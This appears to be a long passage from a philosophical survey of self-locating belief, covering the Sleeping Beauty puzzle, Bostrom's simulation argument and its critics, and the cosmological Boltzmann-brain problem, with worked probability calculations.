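Even a person who cares only about truth and counts everyone may have two ways of counting. In the puzzle that philosophers call Sleeping Beauty, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and make her forget the first waking in between. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? If we add up the inaccuracy of every waking, the expected total is

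$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2x^2,$$

which is smallest when *x* is 1/3. If we take the average over her wakings, the 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. In a draft of *Against Self-Location* from April 2024, Adlam observes that the answer depends on which we choose.

Bets don't settle the puzzle either. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, points out that we would first have to decide how Beauty should regard her other copies' gains and losses. If the researchers repeated the experiment every week, the coin would land heads in half of the weeks, but only a third of the wakings would fall in those weeks. Barlow thinks the hard part is saying precisely how either frequency should determine her credence.

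### From all to almost all

If neither bets nor accuracy fixes the credences, Adlam can allow duplicates any split that adds up to 1. One objection is that a change to a single observer could then move someone from certainty to a very different credence. Adlam credits McQueen with an argument in which a thousand observers become simulations one at a time. It resembles Bostrom's earlier argument about the dungeon. Suppose 91 of the 100 cells are blue, then 92, and so on up to 100. When all 100 are blue, every prisoner can deduce that his cell is blue. Bostrom finds it plausible that the prisoners' confidence should gradually approach 1 as the number of blue cells approaches 100.

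Adlam replied to McQueen that your certainty that you are not a simulation can rest on the claim that nothing with your experiences is a simulation. A single simulated duplicate would make that claim false. Adlam adds that your certainty plausibly has to rest on this claim. A simulated duplicate would also have any evidence in your experiences, so that evidence can be reliable only if such a duplicate is impossible.

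But the objection was about a different claim, that you yourself are not a simulation. The dungeon also shows that you can be certain of something even when your experiences don't rule out the alternative. A prisoner's experience is compatible with being in a red cell, but he is certain that his cell is blue because he knows that all the cells are blue. If one cell in a thousand is red, he can no longer deduce that his own is blue, but this doesn't tell him how confident he should be that it is.

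Still, the objection gives less support to equal credence than it seems to. Suppose a prisoner gives each red cell *w* times as much weight as a blue one. If *r* of the hundred cells are red, his credence that he is in a red cell is

$$\frac{rw}{rw + (100 - r)}.$$

If *w* is 3, his credence in red is 75% when half of the hundred cells are red, 25% when ten are, 3% when one is, and 0 when none is. His credence in blue approaches 1 smoothly, as Bostrom wanted, although with ten red cells his credence in red is two and a half times the 10% that equal credence would give. To be 99% sure of being in the only red cell among a thousand, he would need a *w* of 98,901. Continuity therefore gives him a reason to keep *w* the same from one dungeon to the next, but no reason to set it at 1.

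### Science in a very large universe

A more serious objection comes from cosmology. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that black holes evaporate by giving off random radiation, so a black hole has a tiny chance of emitting a boot, a computer or a human brain in any state. A cloud of gas could also produce a Boltzmann brain. In a vast enough universe, all of these things happen. Bostrom argues that the leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe, in which every possible human observation is made by somebody somewhere.

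He illustrates the problem using the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers measure its temperature at about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1. If the universe is vast, the rival theory also implies that some observers measure 2.7, because they are deluded or live in a freak patch of space. So "somebody measures 2.7" is practically certain on both theories, and learning it can't favour either.

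Philosophers of science have long known that people can protect a theory from contrary evidence by changing some other assumption. Bostrom's problem is worse, because the evidence doesn't even make one theory more probable than the other. The argument isn't specific to astronomy, so a person who believes in a vast universe would have no evidence about anything of ordinary size. She might even lose her evidence that the universe is vast. Assuming that we mostly see what is really there doesn't help, because chance processes also produce real thermometers in real patches of space at 2.7 kelvin, together with people who read them correctly. Bostrom allows that we may still have evidence about the very largest structures, such as superclusters of galaxies.

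Bostrom's remedy is to state the evidence as "*we* measure 2.7" and apply the Self-Sampling Assumption. Suppose that, whichever theory is true, one in every million observers who measure the temperature is deluded and gets the other theory's figure. Then 999,999 in a million observers measure 2.7 if the first theory is true, and one in a million does if the second is true. Measuring 2.7 therefore multiplies the odds on the first theory by 999,999. The assumption connects credences with known fractions, as another widely accepted principle connects them with known chances.

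Cosmologists can learn from this measurement without giving every observer exactly equal credence, as long as they don't give enormous weight to the deluded. If you give each deluded observer *w* times the weight of an accurate one, measuring 2.7 raises the odds on the first theory by a factor of 999,999/*w*. Even if you thought a deluded observer a thousand times as likely to be you as an accurate one, the odds would still go up about a thousandfold. Someone who set *w* at 999,999 would learn nothing from the measurement about which theory is true, and on Adlam's view that choice is as rational as any other.

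### Keeping places out of beliefs about the world

Adlam rejects Bostrom's calculation at an earlier point. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum coined "Relevance-Limiting Thesis" for the view that learning who, where or when you are should never change your credences about which possible world is actual. He thinks it is false. Adlam thinks it is false for superficial cases, such as a sleeper who looks at a clock and learns how long she slept, but true for pure ones. If all the places you might be are in one world, learning which one you occupy can't tell you which world that is.

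Bradley had drawn a similar distinction between beliefs that change because the truth changes, as when you watch the hands of a clock move, and beliefs that change because you discover something that was already true, as when you glance at your watch. On Bradley's view, only the second kind of change can teach you about the world. Adlam expects the two distinctions to agree in most cases about time, but notes that Bradley's is hard to apply to clones who wonder at a single moment which clone they are.

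There is a good argument for the thesis. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody will secretly make 999 exact duplicates of you at noon. Under some rules that let self-locating credences affect beliefs about the world, a minute later you should be 99.9% sure that the duplicates exist, even though you have noticed nothing. Adlam's method avoids this by setting credences in worlds first. One version is the philosopher Christopher Meacham's *compartmentalized conditionalization*. You eliminate every possible world that contains nobody with your total evidence, rescale your credences in the remaining worlds to add up to 1, and then divide each world's share among the places you might occupy in it.

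In Sleeping Beauty, this method gives heads a credence of 1/2 when Beauty wakes. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, her credence stays at 1/2, because she wakes on Monday whichever way the coin landed. Under the usual rule, if she starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 each for tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday, learning that it is Monday leaves 1/2 for heads against 1/4 for tails, which raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Adlam thinks the constant 1/2 is correct. Barlow observes that people who give this answer have to redefine conditional probability.

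Under Meacham's method, measuring the background radiation doesn't change your credences in the two theories. Both theories imply that somebody has exactly your evidence, including a reading of 2.7, so you eliminate no worlds. The method therefore prevents an astronomer from drawing conclusions about the sky, just as it prevented the blue-haired copy from drawing conclusions about the weather.

Meacham's method can go wrong in a small world too. To illustrate the cosmological case, Bostrom imagines three rooms in an otherwise empty world. God tosses a fair coin and creates a man in each room. If the coin lands heads, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white ones. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. If you treat yourself as a random one of the three, your credence in heads should now be 2/3. Under Meacham's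 method it should stay at 1/2, because somebody has a black beard either way.

Suppose that God also assigned the beards to the rooms at random. In cases like this one, Barlow imagines an outside observer who telephones one of the rooms. Barlow's principle is that the observer and the man in the room should agree about the coin once they have shared everything they know. Say the observer calls room 2 and the man there reports a black beard. A black beard in room 2 was twice as likely if the coin landed heads, so the observer's credence in heads rises to 2/3. The man has now learned his room number, and under Meacham's method he too moves to 2/3, because he can eliminate the worlds where the man in room 2 has a white beard. But he would have moved to 2/3 whichever room the observer had called. He knew this before the phone rang, but his credence was still 1/2.

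This is a serious problem for the method. It also suggests how observations can matter without equal credence. If the bearded man's weights for the three rooms don't depend on who has which beard, a black beard will favour heads by two to one, whatever the weights are.

### What a theory says about one thermometer

In a section on vast worlds in the April 2024 draft, which is absent from the September version, Adlam argues that Bostrom misunderstands what a scientific prediction is. Theories usually give the probability that a system in one state now will be in another state later, rather than just predicting that an observation will occur somewhere. We can work out that probability without counting how many such systems the universe contains. On this view, evidence supports theories in a vast universe exactly as it does in a small one.

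Take a physicist who is testing two theories of a radioactive material. According to one theory, each atom has a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, and according to the other the chance is 90%. She watches a sample of a thousand atoms, and about half of them decay. In a vast universe, somebody sees this result on either theory. But the first theory makes it likely for *any* particular sample of this material, and the second makes it extremely unlikely. If *p* is the chance of the result in each laboratory where she might be, and her credences in being in those laboratories are $c_i$, her credence in getting the result is

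$$\sum_i c_i\, p = p,$$

since the $c_i$ add up to 1. Her split between the laboratories drops out, so Adlam can say that it is optional and that the experiment is still good evidence.

This answers Bostrom better than the Relevance-Limiting Thesis does, but it is hard to hold both. Under Meacham's method, the physicist's records favour neither theory, because worlds of both kinds contain somebody with those records. To count the records as evidence, Adlam has to say that the physicist learned something about her own sample, not just which laboratory is hers. The physicist's case is only partly pure, because many laboratories in the same world fit everything she knew before the experiment, but a physical process in each of them produced its result. If that process is what matters, she can learn from the decays, but then Adlam has to drop Meacham's method in a vast universe.

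That would fit with what Adlam and Barandes say about the many-worlds interpretation. They argue that nearly every pattern of observations occurs on some branch, so an observer can't expect past regularities to continue unless she assumes she is on a suitably regular branch. A vast universe also contains nearly every pattern, but each laboratory in it gets one result, with a definite chance of getting it. Under many-worlds, every result occurs and no chance process picks one.

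The answer also has limits, some of which Adlam acknowledges. It assumes that the physicist has a sample in front of her, which she wouldn't if she were a Boltzmann brain. It also works only if the chance is the same wherever she might be. A footnote in the draft considers a universe with some overall property, such as a colour, that differs from one era to another. No theory of how things change from moment to moment predicts which colour you will see, and Adlam agrees that a prediction would need self-locating credences. Adlam replies that scientists don't usually test theories this way, because their data are mostly about how things relate to one another.

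Some theories do make predictions of the exceptional kind, such as the cosmological theories Bostrom mentions in which the constants of physics vary over vast distances. Suppose that in one such theory a constant has our measured value in 90% of inhabited regions, and in another it has that value in 10% of them, with the laws fixing which regions those are. If you give every region equal credence, your measurement favours the first theory by nine to one. But if you may weight the regions as you like, you can make it favour either theory, or neither.

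## The argument that you are probably a simulation

In 2003, Bostrom published an argument for basing your credence that you are a simulation on the fraction of observers who are simulated. It assumes that a computer program could have conscious experiences like yours, and that a technologically mature civilisation, which Bostrom calls posthuman, would have enormous computing power. He estimates that simulating all of human history would take between $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about $10^{42}$ operations per second. Such a computer could run at least a million of these simulations, which he calls ancestor simulations, every second.

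The estimates are this low only because the simulators can leave out most of the physical detail. Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) emphasises that Bostrom's simulators omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars only roughly, and edit people's memories if anybody notices a mistake.

### Counting simulated people

Let $f_p$ be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and $f_i$ the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations. An interested civilisation runs *N* of them on average, and an average of *H* people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation then contributes, on average, *H* unsimulated people and $f_p f_i N H$ simulated ones, so the simulated fraction is

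$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_p f_i N H}{f_p f_i N H + H} = \frac{f_p f_i N}{f_p f_i N + 1}.$$

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a billion simulations. Then $f_p f_i N$ is 100,000, and only one person in 100,001 is unsimulated. Since *N* is probably huge, $f_{sim}$ will be close to 1 unless $f_p$ or $f_i$ is close to 0. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

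1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences of a human type is simulated.

The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many ancestors as those that don't. Carlsmith imagines two civilisations for which this is false. One has ten people before it matures, and later runs a thousand simulations of ten people each. The other has a billion people and never runs any. According to the formula, 500 people out of every 501 are simulated, but the true figure is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a fix in 2011. The philosopher David Chalmers raised another problem: posthuman civilisations might also produce unsimulated people with experiences like ours, for example by settling other planets.

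### From the fraction to yourself

So far the argument is only about civilisations and computers. To reach a conclusion about you, Bostrom adds a "bland indifference principle". Suppose you knew that a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences were simulated, and had no information suggesting that your own experiences were more or less likely than theirs to be simulated. Your credence that you are simulated should then be *x*. If the third claim is true, that credence should be close to 1.

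Without this principle, Bostrom's reasons for thinking that at least one of the three claims is true are as good as before. But someone who accepted the third could still be confident of being one of the few unsimulated people. Adlam holds that in a world where large numbers of simulations have experiences exactly like yours, you may have either a high or a low credence that you are simulated, because no physical process makes you one or the other.

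Bostrom originally suggested dividing your credence about evenly among the three claims, which would make you about one-third confident that you are simulated. He later put the figure at around 20%. Both figures assume that having human-type experiences tells you nothing about how many people have them. People who answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle instead give more credence to possibilities in which there are more wakings. If you reason that way here, and start with a credence of 1/3 that there are a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one and 2/3 that there are none, being simulated gets a weight of 1/3 × 1,000,000,000. Being unsimulated gets 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, since both possibilities contain unsimulated people. The odds that you are simulated are therefore about 333 million to one. So Bostrom's figures depend on dividing your credence evenly among the people within a world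 without favouring worlds that contain more people.

Bostrom defends his principle with an analogy about DNA. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain sequence of junk DNA, which has no noticeable effects. If that is all you know, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

That is plausible, but the uncertainty about DNA is superficial in Adlam's sense. You inherited your DNA from particular parents, and a laboratory can test your blood. Your cousin can also ask whether you carry the sequence, and if only 10% of your family do, you should both become less confident that you carry it. The analogy shows that a fraction is a sensible starting point for an ordinary fact when you know nothing else about it. It doesn't show how to divide your credence among exact duplicates when no blood test could tell you which one you are.

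*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) uses the same step to construct a parallel argument that you are probably a freak observer, such as a Boltzmann brain. This conflicts with the conclusion that you are probably a simulation, and the article rejects the reasoning behind both arguments.

### What you already know about yourself

Bostrom's principle is broader than Elga's and Builes's because it covers people with human-type experiences who are not your duplicates and may differ from you in many ways. It has problems of its own.

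Weatherson (2003) asks in *Are You a Sim?* what general rule could support the argument. The rule can't be that your credence in having any property should match the fraction of people who have it, because you may know that you like spaghetti westerns and that most people don't. Restricting the rule to properties that you don't know whether you have isn't enough. Weatherson imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. Hardly anybody else has had an experience quite like that. Weatherson defines a "suman" as a human who has had that experience or a simulation who hasn't.

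If more than 90% of people are simulations, more than 85% must be sumans, because nearly all simulations lack the experience. The woman doesn't know whether she is a simulation or whether she is a suman, so under the rule she should be more than 90% confident that she is a simulation and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. She should therefore be at least 75% confident that she is both. Anyone who is both has not had the experience, so she should be at least 75% confident that last night didn't happen as she remembers it, which is absurd.

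She can avoid this by applying the rule to the credences she would have before considering her own experiences, and then updating on those experiences. But the argument then also needs the premise that all her evidence is equally likely for a human and for a simulation. Weatherson sees no good reason to accept this. If her evidence includes the irritation of her eyes, no simulation can have it, since simulations don't have eyes. Even if her evidence consists only of experiences, she could have no reason to think them more likely for a human and still lack a reason to think them equally likely. Weatherson concludes that she may be very confident that she is human, even if she knows that most people like her are simulations.

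Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and not the rest. Bostrom relies on our evidence about physics to calculate how many simulations a planet-sized computer could run. But he has to assume that we have no good evidence for everyday claims such as "I have two real human hands" in order to apply the indifference principle, yet most people would say they know at least as much about their hands as about the limits of computation.

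One reply is that either you are simulated, and there is nothing left to prove, or you are unsimulated, and your evidence about computers is sound. Birch answers with a variation on the DNA example. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no idea whether you are a carrier, you can't rely on the 60% figure, and if you have reason to think you aren't one, you shouldn't set your credence by it. Someone who can trust the figures on computing power only if she is unsimulated has the same problem.

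Another reply is that the computers we see give us a lower limit on the simulators' computing power, because any machine simulating them must be at least as powerful. Birch points out that simulators only have to give one observer the impression that supercomputers exist, without building a working virtual one.

Birch accepts selective scepticism in one case, which comes from Elga. If you know that the world contains a physical person and a simulation with exactly the same experiences, both have the same evidence and beliefs about the world, so you can doubt which of them you are without doubting your physics. But their experiences must match exactly. If you learn that bananas are a different colour for the simulation, you can no longer be sure what colour bananas are. Birch thinks it very unlikely that a posthuman civilisation would reproduce anyone's experiences exactly.

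The argument therefore faces an objection whether or not the simulated people are your exact duplicates. If they are, Birch's objection loses its force, but your uncertainty is pure, and Adlam denies that you must then assign equal credence. If they aren't, Birch's objection applies, though Adlam's main one doesn't. Adlam adds that the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people then matters much less, because you can ask directly how compatible your experiences are with being a simulation.

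### Carlsmith's two arguments

Carlsmith divides simulation arguments into two types. A Type 1 argument, like Bostrom's on the most natural reading, starts from our evidence about what advanced computers could do. It is therefore open to Birch's objection, and to the related objection that a simulated person has never seen the world where the computers run.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an office worker whose government has never misled him. It announces that humanity will run a billion ancestor simulations, but that historical records are incomplete, so no simulated person will have the same books on their shelves as the worker does. If he believes all this, he can look at his bookshelf and conclude that he isn't simulated. To conclude that he probably is, he has to believe the government about the number of simulations but doubt it about the books. Carlsmith doesn't think the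 objections to Type 1 are necessarily fatal, but he considers them a distraction from a better argument.

According to the Type 2 argument, you can give only a tiny credence to the claim both that most people in a class you belong to are simulated and that you are not. The argument includes no claim about what computers can do. Carlsmith sets two main conditions for this limit on your credence. First, if you knew only that you belonged to the class and that a fraction *x* of its members were simulated, your credence in being simulated should be *x*. Second, adding the rest of your evidence shouldn't change that credence. For example, whatever credence you give to the class having 999,999 simulated members for every unsimulated one, only a millionth of that credence can go to cases where you are unsimulated.

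In the office worker's case, we can imagine one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones. On every planet, a government tells people that they are unsimulated and that nobody in the simulations will share their books. Before the office worker knows anything about his own life, a shelf like his seems no more likely to appear on the unsimulated planet than on any of the others. Seeing the shelf therefore gives him no reason to think he is on the unsimulated one. The second condition is met if evidence consists only of experiences, as Carlsmith is inclined to assume. He accepts that people who think of evidence differently may disagree.

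Carlsmith thinks the Type 2 argument also rules out believing that you are an unsimulated human in a world where most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated squid-people. You can tell that you aren't a squid-person, but in a similar world the unsimulated people might be squids who simulate humans.

### Does the better argument depend on duplicates?

Under Carlsmith's first condition, you set aside everything you know about yourself except that you belong to a certain class. Many people in one world fit that description, so his version of the argument uses credences over centres in a single world. But someone could reach the same conclusion without such credences.

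Suppose exactly one person in the world has the office worker's books. Then "the shelf is on the real planet" and "the shelf is on simulated planet 17" describe different possible worlds, each with one centre that fits his evidence. An outsider who saw a photograph of the shelf could also ask which planet it was on. If she thought each planet equally likely, she would be almost certain that its owner was simulated. The office worker's uncertainty is therefore only superficially self-locating, and Adlam's objection to pure credences doesn't apply.

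This also shows how the ratio can matter for people who are not duplicates. The more simulated histories there are, the more chances a shelf like his has to occur in one of them. Adlam is right that the ratio doesn't settle the question by itself. Simulators might prefer exciting lives to those of office workers, and then an ordinary shelf would be some evidence of being unsimulated. But with a billion simulated planets, that preference would have to be very strong to outweigh the numbers.

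The argument does need an even *ur-prior*, the credences it would be rational to have before any evidence. The van passenger's 2/3 was a guess about a process she could have investigated on later trips, but treating all billion and one planets alike is a guess about simulators whom nobody has met. It is reasonable as a guess, but Weatherson's complaint still applies, because not knowing of any difference between the planets isn't evidence that there is none.

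Pure uncertainty returns if the universe is large enough to contain both simulated and unsimulated people with exactly your shelf and your memories. Carlsmith thinks it would be odd if exact duplication made much difference. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulations of someone with exactly her present experiences, including the belief that she is about to press the button. In her place, Carlsmith would not feel comfortable assuming that he was the real scientist. He would feel the same discomfort if a slightly faulty scanner made each simulation see its own random speckles of light instead of the scientist's, and he doubts that repairing the scanner should matter.

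Under Adlam's view, the repair matters, but in the opposite direction from what we might expect. With a perfect scanner, the scientist may set her credence however she likes. With a faulty one, the description "the person who sees this pattern of speckles" picks out a single observer. If the patterns are random and equally likely for everyone, an outsider would give odds of a billion to one that this observer is simulated. Adlam's method sets credences in worlds first, and on that method the scientist should agree.

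Now suppose that all the observers have the same experiences for a minute, and only then see speckles. During that minute, the scientist is free to be 99% confident that she is real. But she knows that, whichever pattern appears, she will soon have to be almost certain that she is simulated. It is hard to see why she should be free to wait until then. Adlam could consistently reply that the speckles give her something new to ask about. Even so, the case is a good argument for equal credence, or at least against Adlam's method, whenever duplicates expect their experiences to diverge at random.

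### Three ways to wake up as one of ten

In each of the following examples, you wake up and receive news that you have good reason to believe, and it implies that nine out of ten candidates are simulated.

Suppose that last night kidnappers moved 90 of every 100 sleepers in your town into simulations. Each sleeper is now in only one place, and your name refers to you whether or not the kidnappers took you. If they chose at random, you and a cousin abroad who hears the news should both be 90% confident that you are in a simulation. If they began with the streets near the station and you live beside it, you should both be more confident. A list of victims would settle the matter. Carlsmith has a similar example in which aliens put sleepers' brains in vats, and thinks that hearing about it should change your confidence that you still have a body. Bostrom made the same point in a reply to Weatherson,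 arguing that even if the sight of your hands is normally strong evidence that they are real, it stops being so once you learn that this kind of illusion is everywhere.

In one thought experiment, technicians scan your brain while you sleep, leave you in your bed and start nine simulated continuations of you. Ten people then wake in bedrooms that look alike, and each remembers going to bed. No process selects which of them is you. Elga's argument from coin tosses supports a credence of 90% that you are simulated, but on Adlam's view 50% or 5% would be just as rational. If the technicians instead drew lots and woke only one of the ten, as in Elga's Coma case, Adlam would also accept 90%.

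*The distant civilisation.* Beings in another galaxy, who have never heard of you and copied nothing from you, run nine programs whose experiences match yours exactly, including the memories. Center Indifference again gives 90% credence that you are one of the programs, if that is compatible with your evidence, and Adlam again denies that you have to accept this. Some philosophers might also resist by saying that your memories count as evidence partly because real events caused them, so the programs, whose memories have no such cause, don't share your evidence. That reply is weaker in the scan case, because the continuations' memories come from your childhood by way of the scanner. Equal credence also has the strange result that if the beings started another ninety programs tomorrow and you heard about it, you would have to raise your credence from 90% to 99%, although nothing on Earth had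 changed.

Most people would accept a probability of 90% in the town, where a process chose the victims. Ancestor simulations are more like the distant civilisation, because nobody would have moved you into one and the simulators would have invented most of the people in it from incomplete records. So the town gives Bostrom's argument little support, even though the fraction is the same.

### Why the technology would have to fail

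Someone who accepts the limit that Carlsmith describes can still avoid the conclusion by doubting that anyone will ever run so many simulations. It turns out that they need a great deal of doubt. Let *R* be the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one. For any value *r*, your credence that *R* is *r* and you are simulated must be *r* times your credence that *R* is *r* and you are not. Adding up over all the values gives

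$$\frac{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{simulated})}{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{unsimulated})} = \sum_r r \cdot \mathrm{Cr}(R = r \mid \text{unsimulated}),$$

and the right-hand side is the ratio you would expect if you were unsimulated. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, you think there is a 1% chance that our descendants will bring the ratio to a billion, and otherwise expect no simulations. The expected ratio is then ten million, so you should think it ten million times more likely that you are simulated than that you aren't.

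Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, uses an expected ratio of this kind to argue that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Carlsmith answers that we can instead revise what we would expect if we were unsimulated. But to be even 50% confident that you are unsimulated, you would have to reduce that 1% chance to one in a billion, and few people are that sure of anything about the future of computing.

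In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues describe a similar consequence for technology that would put people's brains in vats and feed them false experiences. They apply indifference to the ur-prior, giving equal credence to being each person at each time in a world, whatever that person's experiences. Under this rule, someone who trusts her senses before she has any particular evidence that they are reliable must also trust that most people are undeceived, because her position is no more probable than anyone else's.

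Suppose engineers then begin to develop the technology, and it looks extremely likely to work. She should still be very confident that it won't, either because humanity will end first or because the engineers will run into some obstacle. As a rough example, suppose success would lead to 99 deceived people for every undeceived one, and failure would leave nobody deceived. If she is 95% confident that she is undeceived, she can give success a probability of at most about 5%.

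This is a strange way to forecast an engineering project. The engineers might have sound plans and working prototypes, and she has identified no flaw in either. Dogramaci and colleagues allow that defenders of indifference may have other options. Defenders could, for example, require equal credence only between people with the same evidence. Victims whose experiences differed from hers would then cause her less trouble, but the difficulty would return if the machines gave their victims exactly her experiences. The paper instead explores giving less credence from the start to being someone who is deceived.

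Adlam's view also lets her accept the engineers' forecast and still believe that she isn't one of their victims, as long as those victims are her exact duplicates. If the engineers instead took existing people from their beds, as in the town, she would have to use the odds set by how they chose people.

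## The argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain

Someone has to build a simulation, but if the universe lasts long enough, duplicates of you may also form by accident, in greater numbers than any civilisation could produce. This troubles cosmologists because it seems to follow from the model that best fits their observations.

### How an empty universe could make brains

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) traces the problem to the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained the spread of heat by treating a gas as a huge number of particles in random motion. The entropy of a gas measures how many arrangements of its particles would look the same to us. Disordered states have vastly more arrangements than ordered ones, so random motion almost always increases entropy. But once a gas in a sealed box has reached its highest entropy, its particles will occasionally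 fall into some order by chance. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by $\Delta S$ is roughly $e^{-\Delta S}$, so large fluctuations are far rarer than small ones.

Boltzmann suggested that our whole region of the universe might be a fluctuation of this kind. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington objected that if order arises only by chance, nearly all the fluctuations that contain a mathematical physicist will contain very little else, and certainly not a galaxy. Later physicists extended this reasoning to a bare brain in an otherwise disordered space.

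For most of the twentieth century the problem was a curiosity, because cosmologists expected the universe either to collapse or to thin out until it held nothing that could form a brain. In 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small, constant energy. If so, the galaxies will move out of one another's sight and space will become almost empty. But Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that such a space stays warmer than absolute zero by less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a degree. It would resemble Boltzmann's box of gas, and it could last forever.

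Carroll estimates how often a brain would form there. Suppose a working brain needs at least a gram of matter, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$ protons and neutrons. Its mass is equivalent to roughly $10^{33}$ electronvolts, and each particle of the faint radiation in this space has about $10^{-33}$ electronvolts of energy. Making the brain therefore uses up about $10^{66}$ particles of radiation. This lowers the entropy by about $10^{66}$, so the probability of the brain forming is about $e^{-10^{66}}$.

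If the universe ended at around its present age, the expected number of Boltzmann brains would be indistinguishable from zero. Carroll compares this with a universe that lasts $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds, long enough for its states to start recurring. The expected number of brains is then about

$$e^{10^{122}} \times e^{-10^{66}} = e^{10^{122} - 10^{66}},$$

and subtracting $10^{66}$ from $10^{122}$ makes practically no difference. On Carroll's most generous assumptions, the same universe would contain only $10^{124}$ ordinary observers. The comparison would come out the same if a brain needed a thousand times as much matter. What matters is whether brains can form at all and whether the universe lasts long enough.

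Both are open questions. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack have argued that the quantum state of such a universe, in its final state, doesn't change with time, so particles never come together to form a brain. Other physicists interpret the quantum state differently, or think that the universe never quite settles into this final state. Empty space might also be unstable and decay into a different kind of space before any brains form. Carroll calculates that to prevent them, it would have to decay so fast that the Earth would have about a one in a hundred million chance of being destroyed each century.

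### The traditional argument

Any arrangement of matter can form by chance, so some Boltzmann brains would match your brain exactly. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard defines Superabundance as the hypothesis that a large majority of all the brains that ever go through the states your brain has just gone through will be Boltzmann brains, and that they will have the same experiences as you while they do. The claim about experiences depends on *phenomenal internalism*, the view that brains with exactly the same internal physical properties have the same experiences.

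Pittard sets out the usual argument in six steps:

1. Given the apparent scientific support for Superabundance, you should have a very high credence in it.
2. Supposing that Superabundance is true, you should have an extremely high credence that you are a Boltzmann brain.
3. If both of these are right, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be high.
4. So your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be high.
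5. If it should be high, you are not justified in holding beliefs based on your senses or your memory.
6. So you are not justified in holding those beliefs.

The argument for step 2 uses Center Indifference. Suppose that the history of the world contains 1,000 observers with exactly your experiences, and that 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. If your evidence fits all 1,000 and nobody else, you must give each equal credence, so your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 0.999. Step 3 multiplies this number by your credence in the scenario. If you are 95% confident in the scenario, you should be about 95% × 99.9%, or 94.9%, confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. Step 5 follows because the brains' apparent memories come from chance and not from anything that happened to them.

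### Evidence that defeats itself

Many cosmologists respond that they are obviously not Boltzmann brains, so any theory that implies they probably are must be wrong. Carroll thinks this is too hasty. He imagines a scientist who tries to prove she is not a Boltzmann brain by measuring the cosmic microwave background twice. If the radiation in her telescope were a chance fluctuation, it should be gone when she looks again. It is still there, but in a universe with enough fluctuations, nearly everyone who remembers finding the radiation both times is also a fluctuation. The same applies to any other test she remembers performing.

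Carroll rejects these theories for a different reason. If you are a Boltzmann brain, you have never read a physics paper, and your belief that the universe will last long enough to produce Boltzmann brains came into your head by chance. So you would have no reason to believe the theory that led you to think you were one. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable* because they can't be both true and justifiably believed, and he recommends giving them a credence of zero or very close to it before looking at any data.

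Pittard adapts a similar argument from Dogramaci. Only your belief that human scientists have found evidence for Superabundance could require you to think you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But if you think you are probably a Boltzmann brain, you must give up that belief, and with it your only reason for thinking so. Rationality can't require you both to hold the belief and to give it up, so step 4 is false. Since step 3 is safe, either step 1 or step 2 must be false as well.

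This doesn't establish which of the two to reject. It also doesn't show that the universe will end before Boltzmann brains form, since a theory can be true even if nobody could be justified in believing it. Carroll accepts this and defends the near-zero credence partly on pragmatic grounds.

### A label that discredits itself

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, points out that believing you are a Boltzmann brain and believing you are not both seem unstable. If you decide that you are not one, you can trust your memories of what cosmologists have found, and those memories lead you back to the conclusion that you probably are one. He uses an example about a pill to argue that the instability is an illusion in both cases.

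You swallow a pill from a bottle you think contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which describes a drug called Labelscramble that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you can trust your eyes, so you have taken it. If you have taken it, you can't trust the label, so you have no reason to think you took it.

Elga avoids the circle by asking how likely each hypothesis made it that you would see this label. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see it, you can be certain that you took the drug, because you had already ruled out every other explanation. This reasoning doesn't require you to trust the label.

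More realistically, there are other explanations. Someone may have mislabelled the bottle, your eyes may be failing, or you may have taken some other hallucinogen. Suppose you had 20 such explanations in mind, including Labelscramble, and gave each a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that each would make you see this label one time in a thousand, and that you would see it one time in a billion if nothing odd was going on. After reading the label, you should be about 99.95% confident that something odd is going on, but only about 5% confident that you took Labelscramble.

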